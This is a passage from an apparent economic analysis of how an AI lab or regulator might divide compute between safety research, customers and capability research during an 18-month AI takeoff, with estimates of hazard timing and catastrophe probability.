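The third assumption, that learning depends on the share of compute in safety research rather than the amount, is more doubtful. It implies that a lab learns no more from a 5 percent share at the end of the takeoff than from a 5 percent share at the start, even though the later share is eight times as much compute. At the start of the takeoff, customers therefore give up the least for a given gain in safety knowledge.

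Discounting favors delaying safety research, because services given up later count for less. But the discount rate would have to exceed about 69 percent a year just to offset the growth of compute. A rising safety yield would be a better reason to wait, but the yield would have to more than triple over the takeoff before the best plan could shift effort from customers to safety over time.

The timing of the danger supports early work, though not necessarily very early work. Three quarters of the full-speed hazard falls in the last 3 of the 18 months, so knowledge gained by month 15 still protects against that share, and knowledge gained by month 12 protects against 89 percent. A lab that learned something in month 12 instead of month 1 would lose only a small part of the benefit.

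But it could not leave all the work until then, because even if it used all its compute for safety research, it would need more than four months to learn what normally takes a year.

Safety research is best concentrated in the first few months mainly because diverting compute from customers takes more value from them later. With the full-speed timing of danger, the hazard still ahead falls by only 11 percent in the first year, while the value to customers of an extra share of compute rises 2.7-fold. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute therefore falls by about 90 percent over that year. If learning from dedicated compute instead grew with the square root of total compute, the ratio would fall by a little under 60 percent. Early work would still be better, but by much less, and obsolescence would reduce its advantage further.

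### Whose compute to use

The regulator could also take compute from capability research instead of from customers. Starting from the constant 14.8 percent safety share, this removes 25 percent more hazard per unit of compute moved, because slower development also gives safety knowledge more time to build up. But it delays the end of the takeoff, when customers could receive the compute that capability research no longer needs. Taking compute from customers during the takeoff would therefore remove more hazard per unit of services lost if customers could use more than 63.5 percent of all compute afterward. Below that share, taking it from capability research would be better.

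At the baseline budget, letting the regulator also slow capability research lowers the probability of catastrophe by less than one further percentage point. The choice matters more under a much larger budget that lets customers lose 69 percent of their services, because they already have so little compute that taking more would sharply reduce the services they have left. The best plan that leaves capability research alone lowers the probability to 30 percent, and the best plan that also slows capability research lowers it to 21 percent, even if customers could use all the compute freed at the end.

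The answer also depends on how labs use their compute now. If more than about 64 percent goes to capability research, slowing that research is the cheaper source of compute, however much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 73 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. This includes free users, internal use and some safety work, so the share for capability research could be below 64 percent.
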